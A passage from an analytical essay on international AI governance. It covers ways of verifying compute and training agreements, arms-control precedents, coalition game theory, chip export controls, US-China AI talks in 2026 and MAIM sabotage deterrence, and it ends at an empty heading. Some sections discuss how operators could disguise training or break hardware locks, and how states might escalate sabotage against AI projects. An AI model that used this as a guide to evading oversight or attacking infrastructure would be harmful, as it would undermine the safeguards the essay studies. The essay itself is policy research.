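A defector could more easily train a forbidden model in a data centre that everyone knows about. An electricity meter can show that the centre is busy but not what it is doing. Software can help identify the type of job from power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the data centre's operator cooperated. At that accuracy, they would still misjudge 50 jobs in every thousand. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against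 an operator that disguises its training.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Even with a perfect count of a company's chips, rivals would not know how capable its newest model is, because companies often use their models internally before releasing them. A rival that judges the company by its released products sees only its earlier work, and if the unreleased model speeds up research, the company's lead will grow without the rival seeing it.

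Companies disclose little about how far they have automated their own research. The law does not require them to disclose most of the information that would show this, Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A government could use those reports to prepare for an emergency, but the other members of an agreement could not use them to check whether a company had kept it.

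An evaluator working inside a company could alert the others to a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. They could use the unreleased model, read training logs, see which teams have booked which chips and ask engineers what they are working on. If a company started a forbidden training run on its main systems, the evaluator might notice within days, long before anyone outside.

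The evaluator would be much less likely to notice a project that the company ran elsewhere with a few trusted staff, since even employees often do not know what other teams are doing. An evaluator also depends on the company for access and may come to depend on it for goodwill or a future job. The arrangement is safer if a body that all the members trust chooses the evaluators, pays them, moves them between companies and receives their reports directly. Unexplained refusals of access should count as a warning in themselves, since a company can otherwise keep an evaluator busy with work it is happy to show.

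### Reports from inside and from spies

Employees who know about a breach can report it without any new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use chips, sensors such as power meters, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are.

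The chance that someone reports a breach in time depends heavily on how many people know about it. As a rough calculation, suppose each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it before the party gains from it. A breach that 200 people know about then has an 87 per cent chance of being reported in time, but one that 50 people know about has only a 39 per cent chance. About 73 people would have to know for the chance to reach the 52 per cent that deters a party with no rivalry. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company can run a secret project with fewer people.

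Potential whistleblowers also need somebody to tell and protection afterwards. Baker and colleagues cite press coverage of leading AI companies suppressing whistleblowers, and a government behind the breach can do far worse than a company. Somebody has to check each report, since a spoiler may have planted it.

National intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the other side's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages and photographing buildings from above. However, an agency may not be able to show other countries its evidence without exposing how it obtained it, and an accusation without evidence is easy to deny. Companies cannot lawfully spy on each other in this way, so an agreement among companies could rely on this kind of detection only if governments chose to help.

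### Rules built into the chips

Engineers could also build the checking into the chips. Aarne and Petrie analyse a proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A small extra processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could produce trustworthy reports of what the chip had done, or block operations that the rules forbid.

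Those two uses lead to different kinds of agreement. Under a monitored agreement, each state can see whether the others comply and abandon its own restraint if they don't. Under an enforced agreement, every chip blocks forbidden work, and nobody can change the rules unless all or most members sign the update. The enforced agreement might seem more stable, because a state can't simply decide to leave.

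Aarne and Petrie reach the opposite conclusion for most circumstances. In their model, an agreement is more stable when defecting first adds less to a state's chance of winning. Under a monitored agreement, the others can respond as soon as they detect a breach, which keeps q close to 0.5. Under an enforced agreement, a state that secretly finds a way around the locks can race while its rivals' chips are still locked, and its lead grows while they look for a way to unlock them. If q is 0.6 under monitoring and 0.9 for a state that has broken the locks, only the monitored agreement stays below the limit of 0.74.

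Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breach so powerful that a short head start would decide the race. Detection would then come too late for a response, so only rules that prevent the breach would help. They consider this implausible at present, because detection would be almost immediate and the defector would have to finish within hours. They also accept that a monitored agreement can collapse suddenly, since every member still has many unrestricted chips it could switch to forbidden work.

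Their model leaves out rivalry, and including it strengthens the case for enforcement. Monitoring works by making a breach unattractive, but a spoiler still finds it attractive. With w at 0.5, the limit on q falls to 0.58, so even a monitored agreement with a q of 0.6 fails. Locks stop a spoiler as long as they hold, however much it wants its rivals to fall behind. But a spoiler also has the strongest motive to break them, and it could use the rules against its rivals. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has freed its own chips from the locks and then refuses to sign the updates its rivals' chips need to keep running. Letting other members extend the old rules would prevent this, though it could also let some members avoid a stricter update.

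Factories would have to make the locks honestly too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A thief who needs only one compromised device to extract a powerful model would run a one in a thousand risk of detection.

Nobody can choose between these two agreements yet, because the hardware isn't ready. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include on-chip meters that count calculations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in enforcement. The meters would take up little space, less than 1 per cent of an H100 in one design, but Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Nvidia's chips already contain activity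 counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults rather than resist fraud, and the chips' owners can access them through the chip's own software.

Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If work had started in earnest in April 2026, governments could expect adequate coverage between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so a few factories would no longer be a convenient place to install the controls. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that the more effective ways of checking how chips are used will take at least two years to develop.

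The delay also affects monitored agreements. Aarne and Petrie's argument that monitoring keeps q near 0.5 assumes fast and reliable detection, which they expect flexHEGs to provide. An agreement signed in 2026 would have to rely on chip records, evaluators, employees and spies. These could take weeks or months to expose a breach, so the first defector would have a better chance of winning than in Aarne and Petrie's favourable case.

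### What an inspection gives away

States have often refused inspections that would have let them spend less on weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state could arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter the first state from cheating. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to use the information to attack or build up its own arms. If the access needed to detect cheating also makes an attack attractive, no level of monitoring will satisfy both states.

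Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Americans, who had missed much of Iraq's earlier programme, took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding. The inspections never settled whether Iraq still had active programmes, and the United States invaded in 2003.

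Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of revealing how weak they were. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard. Most agreements between the Cold War superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. We can't conclude that the trade-off caused that much arming, because they chose the settings and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. But the same problem appears in such different countries and periods that it is unlikely to be peculiar to nuclear weapons or the Cold War.

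They expect the trade-off to be worst when a weapon is small, resembles civilian equipment, or sits next to other secrets, and AI looks like a hard case by these criteria. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical, so checking one would mean inspecting the other. An inspector in a data centre may be able to access a model's weights, the company's training methods and its customers' data.

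The trade-off is worst when the inspector may be a spoiler, because rivalry raises the amount of inspection needed and lowers the amount that is safe. In an invented example, an inspection regime has a chance a of catching a breach in time, but also teaches each side how to cripple the other's data centre. The centre is worth 10, and what the inspectors learn cuts the cost of attacking it from 10 to 10(1 − a). Under the requirements in the table above, two parties with a w of 0.25 need a to be at least 0.71 to prevent secret racing, but sabotage becomes worthwhile once a exceeds 0.75. If w is 0.5, they need a to be at least 0.84, but sabotage becomes worthwhile above 0.5. Once w passes about 0.27, no amount of inspection can prevent both secret racing and sabotage.

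Limited-disclosure methods try to expose a breach without revealing information that would help an attacker. Baker and colleagues describe one in which devices that both sides have examined record the data that chips exchange or the power they draw. A small computing cluster that both sides guard can then rerun part of the declared work and check the result against the record. The inspecting side would learn whether the company had told the truth without seeing its model or code.

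One difficulty with this scheme is that rivals may never agree on a processor they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect tamper-resistant evidence of what goes in and out of a cluster without one. Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that each bloc supply its own security chip, with the device locking if the two chips disagree. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would vary the method by site, using more automated checks and giving foreign inspectors less physical access at data centres that matter to national security.

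These methods do not work perfectly yet. If they did, *a* could rise in the example above without making sabotage any easier, and rivals with a *w* of 0.5 could accept the inspections they need. Baker and colleagues expect defectors to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and a monitoring device could hide a back door. The methods also cover only computers that a party has declared. Finding undeclared ones still takes searches, informants or spies, which a suspicious government is least willing to allow.

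### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is one of the largest known breaches of an arms treaty, and other governments could not prove it for well over a decade. The convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme.

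The programme grew to 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* puts the programme's scientific staff in the thousands. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. The Soviet Union ran the programme in secret after the United States had given up its own in 1969, and slides published by CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, list the chance of a one-sided advantage among the Soviet motives.

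Western governments did suspect a breach. In 1979 anthrax escaped in Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet military had one of its biological weapons institutes. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention. Without a right to inspect, the United States could not settle the matter. The Soviet Union had also been falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, so governments with no evidence of their own heard charges from both sides.

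The secret held even though many people were involved. At Vector, an institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 were officially cleared to know that the work was offensive. Others were told it was defensive or civilian. One senior scientist later scoffed that anybody would have understood what it was for, which suggests that loyalty and fear kept people quiet as much as ignorance did. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access to Vector would have heard the cover story.

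The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the convention took effect. The United States and Britain protested privately in the spring of 1990 and then pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure.

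The others had more chance to act before the Soviet Union benefited from the breach than the long delay suggests, though largely by luck. In 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of older strains without genetic modification, and the delivery systems could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. If a secret AI project gave its owner a decisive lead within a year, the others would have no time to wait for a defector to reveal it.

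The dispute continued after the exposure. Visits to Soviet sites began in 1991, and a statement signed in September 1992 promised the Americans and British access to Russia's military laboratories. The arrangement was reciprocal, and Russian negotiators used this to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted on agreeing definitions and rules for the visits before anyone entered a military site. The talks ended in 1996. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the convention. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

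## Who has to join, and what to do about those who will not

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it in secret. A party can also refuse to join an agreement and openly benefit from the restraint of those who joined. Inspections don't help against such a party, because it has made no promise to break. The members have to work out whether there are enough of them to go ahead alone, and whether to pay, persuade or penalise the outsiders.

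### How many members an agreement needs

Economists have studied this problem mostly through environmental treaties. No outside authority can enforce these treaties, so they have to be self-enforcing, meaning that members keep them out of their own interest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines which of them would last. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

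Suppose ten parties can each choose to hold back. A party that holds back loses 2.5 but gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. A party that held back alone would lose a net 1.5. If k parties hold back, each of them gets k − 2.5 and each outsider gets k. Two parties would lose 0.5 each, but three would gain 0.5 each, so three is the smallest coalition whose members gain from holding back.

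The coalition of three is also the only stable one. If one member left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop too, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider would not want to join, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. If one member leaves a coalition of four, the other three still do better to carry on, and the leaver's payoff rises from 1.5 to 3. Members of every larger coalition also gain by leaving.

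This stable agreement achieves little, giving the ten parties a total of 22.5 when they would get 75 if all of them held back. Barrett likewise concludes that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements can do little to improve on no cooperation. He finds this both in a model of which countries sign and on what terms, and in a model of repeated dealings where countries can use only punishments they would not prefer to call off.

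The outsiders in this example are free-riders. Now suppose that each unrestrained outsider also takes 0.4 from each restrained member, as companies that don't slow down take customers from one that does. The outsiders are then spoilers, because they gain from the members' weakness. In a coalition of k, each member gets k − 2.5 − 0.4(10 − k), and each outsider gets 1.4k.

| Members | Each member, no rivalry | Each outsider, no rivalry | Each member, with rivalry | Each outsider, with rivalry |
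|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −2.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | −0.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.1 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |

The smallest coalition that benefits its members now has five parties, and five is again the only stable size. A coalition of five achieves more than a coalition of three would, but it is harder to assemble. Each member gets 0.5 while each outsider gets 7, so everyone has a strong reason to wait for others to join.

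To keep all ten parties in the coalition, the members would have to penalise any that left. Without rivalry, leaving the full coalition raises a party's payoff from 7.5 to 9, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough. With rivalry, leaving raises it from 7.5 to 12.6, so the penalty has to be 5.1. Spoilers therefore increase both the number of members an agreement needs and the penalty needed to keep them in.

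A rule that the agreement ends if anyone leaves would not deter a party from leaving. The leaver would get 0 if the agreement ended, but it can count on the nine remaining members to carry on, because they would still get 6.1 each by doing so.

Frontier AI has fewer than ten major competitors, and having few parties can help hold an agreement together. With the same payoffs but only three parties, the agreement benefits its members only if all three join, and none will leave because the other two would then stop cooperating. This is true with or without the rivalry. But relative gains also matter more when there are few competitors, as Snidal argued.

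The example also assumes that each party's restraint does the same amount of good whatever the others do. If one racer is enough to cause the full danger, restraint by the other nine doesn't reduce it. If each party gets a benefit of 10 when all ten hold back and no benefit otherwise, a party that leaves the full coalition gets at most 3.6, which is 0.4 from each of the other nine, compared with 7.5 for staying. The members don't need a penalty to keep it in. But if only nine joined, each would lose 2.9, so a single party that thinks the danger is imaginary can prevent the agreement from starting. Anyone who believes that one reckless developer could cause the disaster should worry more about parties that never join than about members that later leave.

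### Spoilers in peace processes

Mediators in civil wars have more experience with spoilers than anyone in AI policy. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. These spoilers want the agreement to collapse, whereas the outsiders in the ten-party example profit from the agreement and want its members to keep it. An AI developer could be either kind, depending on whether the agreement leaves it free to race or threatens to stop it.

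GSDRC's *Spoiler problems in peace processes*, a summary of Stedman's work, describes three types of spoiler. Limited spoilers have limited goals, such as a share of power. Greedy spoilers want more or less depending on the losses and risks involved. Total spoilers want all the power and won't change their minds. In the 1990s, the outside powers that oversaw peace processes responded with inducement (giving the spoiler what it wanted), socialisation (bringing its behaviour into line with established norms) or coercion (punishing it).

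In a chapter of the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), Stedman argues that the right response depends on which type of spoiler a party is. A limited spoiler will accept some offer, so inducement can work. A greedy one may accept the offer and then demand more unless it also faces a penalty. A total spoiler resembles a party with a rivalry weight w close to 1, which no agreement can satisfy, so the others have to contain it or manage without it. Giving technology to a total spoiler by mistake makes it stronger, while punishing a party that was only frightened may give it a reason to race.

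Stedman also found that outside powers were the crucial factor in whether spoilers succeeded. The United States and China have no such power above them. They would have to induce or coerce each other to comply, and each could suspect that the other's penalties were meant to win the race rather than protect an agreement.

### Sharing technology and profits

Members can often afford to pay a holdout. In the ten-party example with rivalry, suppose nine parties have joined and the tenth wants 5.1 to join. Each member would pay about 0.57 and gain 1.4 from the tenth party's restraint. But every party would rather be paid than pay. If five members paid five holdouts 5.1 each, each payer would end up with 2.4 and each holdout with 12.6. The payers would still do better than the 0.5 each would get if only those five joined, but few governments would volunteer to pay.

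Payments also have a timing problem when one party leads a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains the problem with a model of two states that accumulate knowledge over time. Each advance brings some immediate benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm both states when either first deploys them. The first state to develop transformative AI wins a prize, and the other suffers a loss. If the leader pays the laggard in instalments to stay out of the race, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and resume racing.

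The leader can avoid both problems by sharing some of its discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. The two states also avoid duplicating research, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring by either side, partly because a leader that hides a discovery often has to forgo the profit from selling it.

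A rivalrous leader also loses less by sharing a discovery than by paying cash. Suppose both states have a w of 0.5. If the leader pays 10 in cash, it values its loss at 15, with 10 for the money and 5 for the laggard's gain. The laggard also values the payment at 15, with 10 for the money and 5 for the leader's loss. A discovery worth 15 to the laggard is as attractive as that payment, but the leader loses only 7.5 by sharing it because it can go on using the discovery. This advantage disappears as w approaches 1, and it shrinks if the laggard uses the discovery to take the leader's customers.

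The bargain also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share because it has little to fear from the laggard, while a laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

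Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that American security guarantees to allies also contributed, and that critics blame civilian help for spreading weapons technology.

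A similar bargain would be harder to design for AI. A model that makes a country's programmers more productive can also help them build the next model, so the leader may have little to offer that would benefit the laggard without also helping it in the race. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader hand over all research up to a certain date. That would keep the laggard a fixed distance behind, which might reassure the leader, but it would also help a laggard that was cheating.

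Companies could instead promise to share profits through a windfall clause. In the version that Bova and colleagues studied, the promises take effect only when every competitor has signed. This protects the first to sign but lets any one company block the scheme.

In the earlier example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, Bova and colleagues' formulas give each team an expected payoff of 0.17 without a clause, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. The half pledge described earlier raises the payoff to 0.36. If both teams pledge everything, it rises to 0.8 and the risk of disaster falls to zero, because neither team cares which of them wins.

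A company with a large lead would be harder to persuade to join. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, a team more than 0.8 ahead does better by refusing a full pledge, since it can already win with few compromises on safety. But two teams drawn at random differ by that much only 4 per cent of the time. Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw when they learn where they stand.

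### Clubs that penalise outsiders

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries willing to cut carbon emissions form a club and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. In his simulations, modest tariffs held together a large coalition that would have fallen apart without them. A club can make staying outside unattractive without paying anyone to join.

Each new member of a club adds to the penalty the club can impose on outsiders. Suppose that in the ten-party example each member can take 0.6 from every outsider by restricting trade, without hurting itself. Without rivalry, an outsider saves 1.5 by not joining. Three members can impose a penalty of 1.8, so a fourth party joins, then a fifth, and eventually all ten. With rivalry, an outsider gains 5.1 by staying out, and it takes nine members to impose a larger penalty. A club of all ten would hold together, because any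 party that left would face penalties from the other nine, but a club of five could not grow to ten by itself. The five founders could draw in the rest only if each could take at least 1.02 from every outsider. Real sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a large outsider can retaliate.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting supply chains for AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. The signatories, which include Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

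These ten countries are not a club in Nordhaus's sense, because their declaration is about sensitive technology and critical infrastructure rather than the pace of AI development, so China could not escape their restrictions by slowing down. They could still form the core of a real club, since several are important to AI chip production, but they would first have to agree to restrain themselves.

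### Denying chips

Export controls on AI chips are the most developed form of coercion now in use that stops short of destroying a rival's project. The United States already restricted shipments to China, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the extension as closing a loophole.

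The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Satellites can reliably spot a data centre only when it has more than ten times that much, so enforcement depends heavily on what operators know about their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also covers linked data centres and access through intermediaries, and that chips already installed abroad may need new authorisation if their use changes.

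The controls could support restraint by giving the leader time. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead over China to allow more time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed. The follower catches up after 24 months. If a shortage of chips holds the follower to three-quarters of full speed, catching up takes 48 months. The leader could then do a good deal of safety work without an agreement and without losing first place.

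A government that feels secure may also be more willing to negotiate. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China.

But a leader that is far enough ahead to slow down may not do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with constant risk, a leader that is too far ahead does better to race than to wait for its rival, unless the risk is very high. American officials also talk about keeping their lead rather than using it to slow down. After returning from China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,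 Bessent says*).

A more basic objection is that the controls restrict China whether or not it holds back. In the ten-party example with rivalry, a penalty of 6 on outsiders keeps all ten parties in. Imposing the same penalty on members too has no effect, because a member still gains 5.1 by leaving. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. The sale would then depend on the age of the chips rather than on China's restraint.

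The controls are also an effort to keep a rival less capable. The United States gives up sales to weaken China, as a spoiler would, but a government that feared a careless or hostile rival might do the same. China cannot easily tell which motive is behind the controls. In the stag hunt at the start, even a developer with no rivalrous motive races if it thinks the chance of facing a spoiler is above one in three. The controls were meant to slow a race, but they could cause one if they raise China's estimate above that level.

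China can also retaliate. In December 2024 it restricted exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other minerals used in semiconductors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely saw this as a response to American chip controls. CNA describes a similar exchange in 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and China replied a month later with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both sides then shelved the measures under a truce. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures again after the November rule.

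Finally, the controls encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose its leverage, and any future inspectors will no longer have only a few factories to watch.

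The case for controls is therefore strongest if the United States plans to slow down alone, and weakest if it wants China to slow down too. To get China to slow down, it would do better to offer licences to buy chips in exchange for restraint that it could check, so that China could escape the penalty by complying. The risk is that the United States could not get the chips back if China cheated. Chips with built-in locks would reduce that risk, but they are not ready.

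### US-China talks in December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not agreed to slow down. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council said it would take place in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In mid-November, VOA reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet working and that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

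These talks are closest to Stedman's socialisation. Before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That might create shared standards without either country giving up capability. An incident channel could also prevent false alarms. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, the United States could explain this before China treated it as an attack. But the governments would have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the calls, and China would still have to judge whether the explanation was true.

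The clearest result of the Shenzhen meeting was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither country has explained how anyone would monitor it.

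Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

So far the two governments have found it easiest to agree on dangers they share, such as accidents and machines starting wars. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with their competition. That competition continues, and the new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an account of the trip in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins." It also reports the economist Cui Fan's view that the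 United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

Progress also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. CNA reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. But Trump's party had just lost control of both chambers of Congress, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that he now had less room to deliver on his promises. She also thought that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had made talks on AI safety less likely, because Chinese officials saw that the American government was divided and they did not know whom to talk to.

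Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its minerals ban ends on 27 January. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

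## Threatening to sabotage whoever races ahead

No court has authority over the United States and China, and so far they have agreed only to talk. Either could try to hold the other back by threatening to disable its most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A spoiler weakens its rivals to get ahead of them, whereas states under MAIM would threaten to weaken theirs to stop anyone from getting too far ahead.

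### How the threat is supposed to work

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fear for their survival in either case and to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects such sabotage, none should attempt such a project.

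The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally to wider hostilities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that favours halting work on superintelligence.)

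Unlike the trigger strategies discussed earlier, sabotage can deter a party with a rivalry weight w of 1. Ending cooperation doesn't hurt such a party, but sabotage takes away the lead it hoped to win. Suppose a state spends 1 on a race and, if its project survives, gains 10 while its rival loses 10. If sabotage succeeds, the only effect is that the state loses the 1 it spent. When w is 0, the state will hold back if sabotage is at least 90 per cent likely to succeed. When w is 1, the threshold is 95 per cent. Both thresholds are high, but they hardly depend on how rivalrous the state is.

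To deter a state from racing ahead by threatening sabotage, a rival has to notice the project, be able to damage it in time, and convince its owner that it would carry out the threat. The rival also has to leave states alone when they hold back, since otherwise they gain nothing by holding back.

### Noticing a project in time

A state under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows that it must respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development offers no such signal. A state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war, and it could hide some of the work. Even if it worked in the open, its rivals might misjudge what its systems could do. MIRI adds that even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do.

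*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, suggests drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Research in which AI only assists people would remain acceptable. Other countries may find it hard to tell when assisted research becomes fully automated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the current work of AI coding agents is arguably already an early stage of AI improving itself.

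Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But this example may count against MAIM, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it could protect data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American warning from 2018 as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project.

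Better monitoring would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach that it needs those inspections to detect. It could threaten something else that the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail than to enforcing a limit. Spies can provide some information before inspections begin, so the plan is not entirely circular, but sabotage based on poor intelligence will sometimes hit the wrong target.

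The critics also disagree about how much warning there would be. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks and be over before anybody could respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects an even slower process, with many small advances arriving at different times in different fields. In that case no single moment would offer total dominance, so none would justify an attack. MAIM therefore suits a transition that is fast enough to alarm other states but still leaves them time to interrupt it.

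### Stopping the project and being believed

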